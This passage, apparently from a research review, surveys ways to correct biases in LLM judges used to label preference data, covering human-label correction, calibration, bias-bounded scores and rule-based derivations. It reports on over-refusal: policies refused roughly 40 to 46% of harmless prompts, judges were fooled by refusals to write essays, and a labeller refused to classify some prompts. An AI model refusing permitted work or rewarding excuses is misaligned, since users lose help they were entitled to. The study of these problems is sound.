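The two Qwen models agreed on 62% of pairs, and the correction recovered about 60% of the performance lost by using the smaller one's labels. Qwen3 30B also did the final grading, so the experiment shows a policy moving from one judge's preferences towards another's. The correction would also work if people labelled the small set, and whoever labels that set has the most influence on the result. Xia and colleagues do not report results for a policy trained only on the correctly labelled fifth of the pairs, so it is unclear how much the smaller model's labels added. *DeDPO* (2026) applies a similar correction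 to models that generate images.

Human labels can also correct the judge itself. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) starts with a judge that gives a confidence level for each choice. If the judge is 80% confident, people should agree with it 80% of the time, both overall and among pairs where one answer is longer. The method uses human-labelled comparisons to adjust the confidence in many such groups at once, and it can search for the groups without a list of biases. Across five datasets, it cut the judge's calibration errors by a median of 64% for the order of the answers, 60% for length and 46% for answers from the judge's own model family.

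Listing the biases still helped. On the largest dataset, about 74,000 comparisons on safety, giving the method information about which answer was longer halved the remaining length error. This helps because the method uses only a numerical summary of each pair's text, and the paper proves that a bias nobody has named can survive if the summary misses both the pattern in the judge's errors and the group of answers they affect. The judge's agreement with people on that dataset also rose, from 63% to 69%, but the researchers did not train a policy on the adjusted verdicts.

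### A limit on biases that someone has measured

Unlike both of those corrections, the method in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) uses no human labels. It measures how much a judge's scores move when something changes that shouldn't matter.

A judge scores a batch of answers. The researchers change one answer in a way that keeps its meaning, for instance by reformatting it, and the judge scores the batch again. Repeating this gives a typical size of movement, $\Delta$. They then shrink all the scores towards a central value by a factor $\alpha$ and add a little random noise. The guarantee is that after another change of the same kind, the reported scores will move by more than a tolerance $\tau$ with probability at most $\delta$, provided that

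$$\alpha\,\Delta\,\sqrt{2/\delta} < \tau$$

With $\tau = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, $\alpha$ has to be below about 0.35. At that limit, if the centre is 5, a score of 9 becomes 6.4 and a score of 3 becomes 4.3. The guarantee comes from this shrinking, since the theorem sets only an upper limit on the noise and holds just as well with almost none.

That makes the method a poor fit for training, a use Feuer and colleagues did not test. In the earlier example of a half-point bonus for length, shrinking the scores to 0.35 of their spread would cut the long answer's advantage at β = 2 from 2.7 times to 1.4, but it would also cut the advantage of an answer that is really one point better from 7.4 times to 2.0. This weakens the influence of both bias and quality, which has the same effect as training with a lower β. Under GRPO the shrinking has no effect, because dividing by the group's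 spread undoes it.

The method is more useful for reporting scores. Feuer and colleagues applied it to four judges on Arena-Hard, with $\tau = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.01$, and the adjusted scores correlated 61 to 99% with the original rankings. But the original rankings came from the same judges, so a bias in those rankings could survive the adjustment and count as a success.

They also measured how well a judge's scores on individual criteria predicted its overall score. The criteria accounted for 74% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's overall scores but only 10% for a 32-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1. The remaining variation comes from some mixture of noise and considerations not in the rubric.

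The guarantee applies to one batch of answers and the kinds of change tested on it. It covers an unmeasured bias only if that bias moves the scores no more than the measured ones do, which can't be known without measuring it. Feuer and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that the scores are accurate. A blind spot is the hardest case. If a judge can't tell a true excuse from an invented one, swapping them doesn't change its scores, so the judge looks perfectly stable.

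### Labels with recorded reasons

Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, let a model classify answers but not choose between them. Llama 3.3 70B assigns each prompt a topic and five yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it asks for step-by-step instructions. It assigns each answer four more, such as whether the answer is mainly a refusal. Eight handwritten rules turn the attributes into one of five verdicts, which the researchers ranked in advance:

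1. helpful compliance
2. justified refusal
3. partial compliance
4. unjustified refusal
5. harmful compliance

The answer with the better verdict wins the pair. If the verdicts tie or no rule applies, the pair gets no label.

In one pair, a user asked for examples of boring and entertaining advertising by lawyers, based on a passage. One answer discussed them and the other declined. Llama classified the topic as harmless, the first answer as informative and the second as a refusal. Under the rules, the first answer was therefore helpful compliance and the second an unjustified refusal. Someone who disagrees with the label can point to the classification, rule or ranking that produced it, and anyone can recompute the label without running Llama again.

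A logic-checking program confirmed that no two rules with different verdicts can apply to the same answer. It can't confirm that the classifications are right, so Lyu and Rahmani compared Llama's reading of 200 prompts with the majority view of six people. Llama wrongly detected a request for step-by-step instructions in 43 of the 182 prompts where the comparison was possible, and never missed a real one. This error matters because, on a sensitive topic, the rules treat answering such a request as harmful and refusing it as justified. Nobody checked the four attributes of the answers.

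Llama responded to eight prompts with a refusal or a message of support instead of a classification. All eight were among the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm. As with the Llama 3 judge in *Direct Advantage Regression*, the model's safety training determined which material the rules could be applied to.

Lyu and Rahmani also had the same Llama model choose verdicts directly from a plain description of the rules. On 443 pairs, its labels matched the recorded ones 350 times and reversed them 93 times. Lyu and Rahmani then trained Gemma 4 12B five times on each set of labels. The policy refused 40.5% of harmless prompts that look dangerous when trained on the recorded labels, and 45.6% when trained on the direct ones. It refused about 85% of toxic prompts in both cases.

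The model and the intended rules were the same in both conditions, so dividing the judgment into steps was enough to reverse a fifth of the labels and change how often the policy refused. No one checked by hand which version of the 93 labels was better. The researchers also chose only pairs that the rules could label, and a program counted refusals by looking for set phrases near the start of each answer.

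### What people have to know beforehand

| Method | What people supply | What a model still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted rubric | The direction of each incentive, and its size if they wish | The items, their scores and the starting weights |
| Human labels on a sample | Their preferences on some pairs | All other labels, uncorrected where the sample has no similar answers |
| Bias-bounded scores | A change that should make no difference | Which answers are good |
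| Recorded derivations | The attributes, the rules and the ranking | Whether each attribute applies |

Correction with human labels requires the least foresight. People only have to know which answer they prefer, which they can often tell without being able to explain it, and the comparison picks up biases that nobody has listed. Bias-bounded scoring requires someone to name a bias precisely enough to produce it on demand. The rubric and the recorded derivations require people to list the relevant behaviours and decide which are good, but this lets them see what they have decided. They can also delegate that work, as the researchers behind the rubric did when they had Claude write the items, but then they have to read all 329 items to know what they have adopted.

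Refusals to write essays fooled Liu and colleagues' judges. A human-labelled sample would have missed this error unless it included some of those refusals, and a stability check would probably have found nothing wrong. Lyu and Rahmani's rules would have ranked the refusals near the bottom, whatever the excuse, as long as Llama recognised the topic as harmless and the answer as a refusal. But if the policy had written the essays, the rules could not have told a good one from a bad one, because both would count as helpful compliance and the pair would get no label.
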